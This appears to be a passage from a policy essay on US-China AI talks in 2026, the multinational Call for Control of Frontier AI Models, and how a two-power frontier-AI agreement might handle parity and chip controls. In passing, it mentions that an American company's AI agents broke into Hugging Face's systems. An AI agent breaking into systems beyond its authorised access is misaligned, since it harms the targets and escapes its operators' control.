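The two governments have started talking about AI, but at a much more modest level. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and on another exchange by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which makes the talks sound more ambitious than their agenda is.

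On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

An incident channel could be very useful. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that the US government wasn't attacking. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A duty to report an accident also doesn't require anyone to stop the work that caused it.

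Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is the closest the two powers have come to mutual restraint, which can take the form of rules on how AI is used. It goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

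But VOA reports that the new understanding didn't appear in any written statement from the summit. The Chinese account was more general, with the state news agency Xinhua quoting Xi as telling Trump that they should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments also haven't defined what counts as a major military action or explained how either would check the other's compliance.

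Seven weeks before the summit, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). The understanding rules out so little that the command may be compatible with it, because an officer could approve an operation that machines then carried out.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether they met that day or agreed on anything. On 3 December, Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, was still calling for closer coordination on AI safety, and UDN's report of his speech mentions no result from a November round. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

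The United States tightened its controls during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He saw no contradiction between the talks and the controls, arguing in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

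Washington is thus trying to reduce the risk of accidents with China while denying China the means to catch up. Both policies may be sensible, but together they don't amount to mutual restraint or a nonproliferation bargain. Trump told reporters after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he also repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins.

### The Call for Control

Other countries have also asked for limits. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its supporters include the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain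 and France did not sign.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories want developers to test their models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Finally, they want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluators, so that the gap between countries doesn't widen.

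The Call isn't binding. Its signatories have not set the thresholds or created the institution, and crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a halt. They have very little frontier AI to limit, and the two countries that have most of it did not join. The signatories also didn't offer to give up frontier AI themselves, which their side of a nonproliferation bargain would require.

It does, however, overlap with the US-China talks on testing before release. In a November 2026 commentary for Caixin, a Chinese news magazine, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two powers next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A testing rule could be a first real limit if it barred developers from releasing models that failed. Bessent's agenda went only as far as comparing test methods, which leaves each government free to ignore the results.

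### Two powers or many

Critics of the combined form could fairly call it a duopoly. Two governments would decide how advanced everyone's AI may be, and one reason for them to cooperate is that they could stop bidding against each other. A country like Egypt would then have to take whatever terms they offered.

A council of two could also change the rules after the agreement takes effect, since the MIRI draft lets the parties move the training thresholds. In ten years, Washington and Beijing might decide that they could safely resume frontier training but others could not. The agreement would then become an ordinary nonproliferation regime, and the other members would have little left to bargain with, like the non-nuclear states after 1995.

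Scher and colleagues defend the small council on practical grounds. Its membership reflects where frontier AI is developed. An agreement is also easier to adjust when fewer governments have to consent, and advances in AI could make a threshold obsolete within months. Verification is simpler between two parties with large intelligence services than among the 22 leaders behind the Call, who would have 231 bilateral relationships to manage. A wider negotiation might produce only terms that every government could accept.

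Still, two governments could not run this agreement by themselves, because its export controls depend on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The draft allows the council to admit states with such influence, and the council would probably have to admit them from the start. Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that the two powers need other states' support, since they can coerce a few states only if most join willingly. The MIRI plan's vagueness about the benefits of joining is therefore a serious gap. The Call suggests that some of the benefits other states want might be quite easy to provide. Its signatories asked for evaluators, expertise and a role in setting standards, all of which the two powers could share without giving away a frontier model.

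A voting rule could also address part of the objection. The United States and China could tighten the limits by themselves but would need the consent of a wider group to loosen them. They could then act quickly against a new danger but could not exempt themselves from the limits.

The charge of a duopoly would probably embarrass Beijing more than Washington. In September, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman whether the new channel meant that China was adopting the narrower American approach. He answered that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik, the Russian news agency. In November, a ministry spokeswoman responded to an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries by saying that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, as Zeng (2026) reported for China News Service. China would also have to explain to the developing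 countries it has courted why it was now helping to shut them out.

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. He might accept a deal with Xi that he would never accept from a UN body, but Xi would want the UN to approve it. Reaching a bilateral agreement first and then taking it to the UN could suit both, but other governments would then have a chance to demand changes.

### Parity, a ratio or neither

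China's public language favours parity. Xi and Trump have agreed to seek a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", as the English version in Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) puts it. The Chinese word for "reciprocity" here, *duideng*, can also mean equal standing, and Xinhua's Japanese edition uses a word that means being on an equal footing. A government that repeats this formula at every meeting could hardly sign a treaty that openly allowed the United States seven times as much computing power as China.

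An equal limit on training would still leave much inequality in place. Under the MIRI draft, neither country could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, but the draft sets no equal cap on the total number of chips in monitored facilities. The United States could therefore run existing models on a far larger scale than China. The Washington naval treaty set unequal limits and compensated Japan in other ways. An AI agreement could instead set equal limits and leave the United States with an advantage in whatever it didn't limit.

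Whether China could catch up also depends on the height of the limit. A high limit applied equally to both countries would let it, but the MIRI limit is so low that both passed it long ago. A freeze at that level would leave China's existing models about seven months behind America's for as long as it lasted, unless China stole the better ones. The freeze would keep China from closing the gap by its own training, although Scher and colleagues write that their agreement would cede the American lead. It would certainly keep the United States from extending that lead.

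China would probably want something more in return for accepting second place, most obviously relief from chip controls. On 1 December its commerce ministry complained that the American rules on remote computing and advanced semiconductors were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to the Hong Kong site HK01. The MIRI draft aims its export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, so China could expect to buy chips for monitored sites once it had joined. That would compensate China for accepting second place, as the freeze on Pacific bases compensated Japan in 1922. In November 2026, however, American policy was moving toward tighter controls.

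China may also prefer to wait. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders are more optimistic, they have reason to expect better terms later. If they come to believe American AI is about to speed up its own development, waiting becomes much riskier, and an equal limit that came with access to chips might look attractive.

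Neither government has yet publicly offered the other parity or a ratio. China seems most likely to accept an agreement that writes parity into the text and offers chips as the inducement. That agreement would require the United States to give up both its fastest progress and its strongest means of denial, which Washington has so far treated as the two things it must keep.
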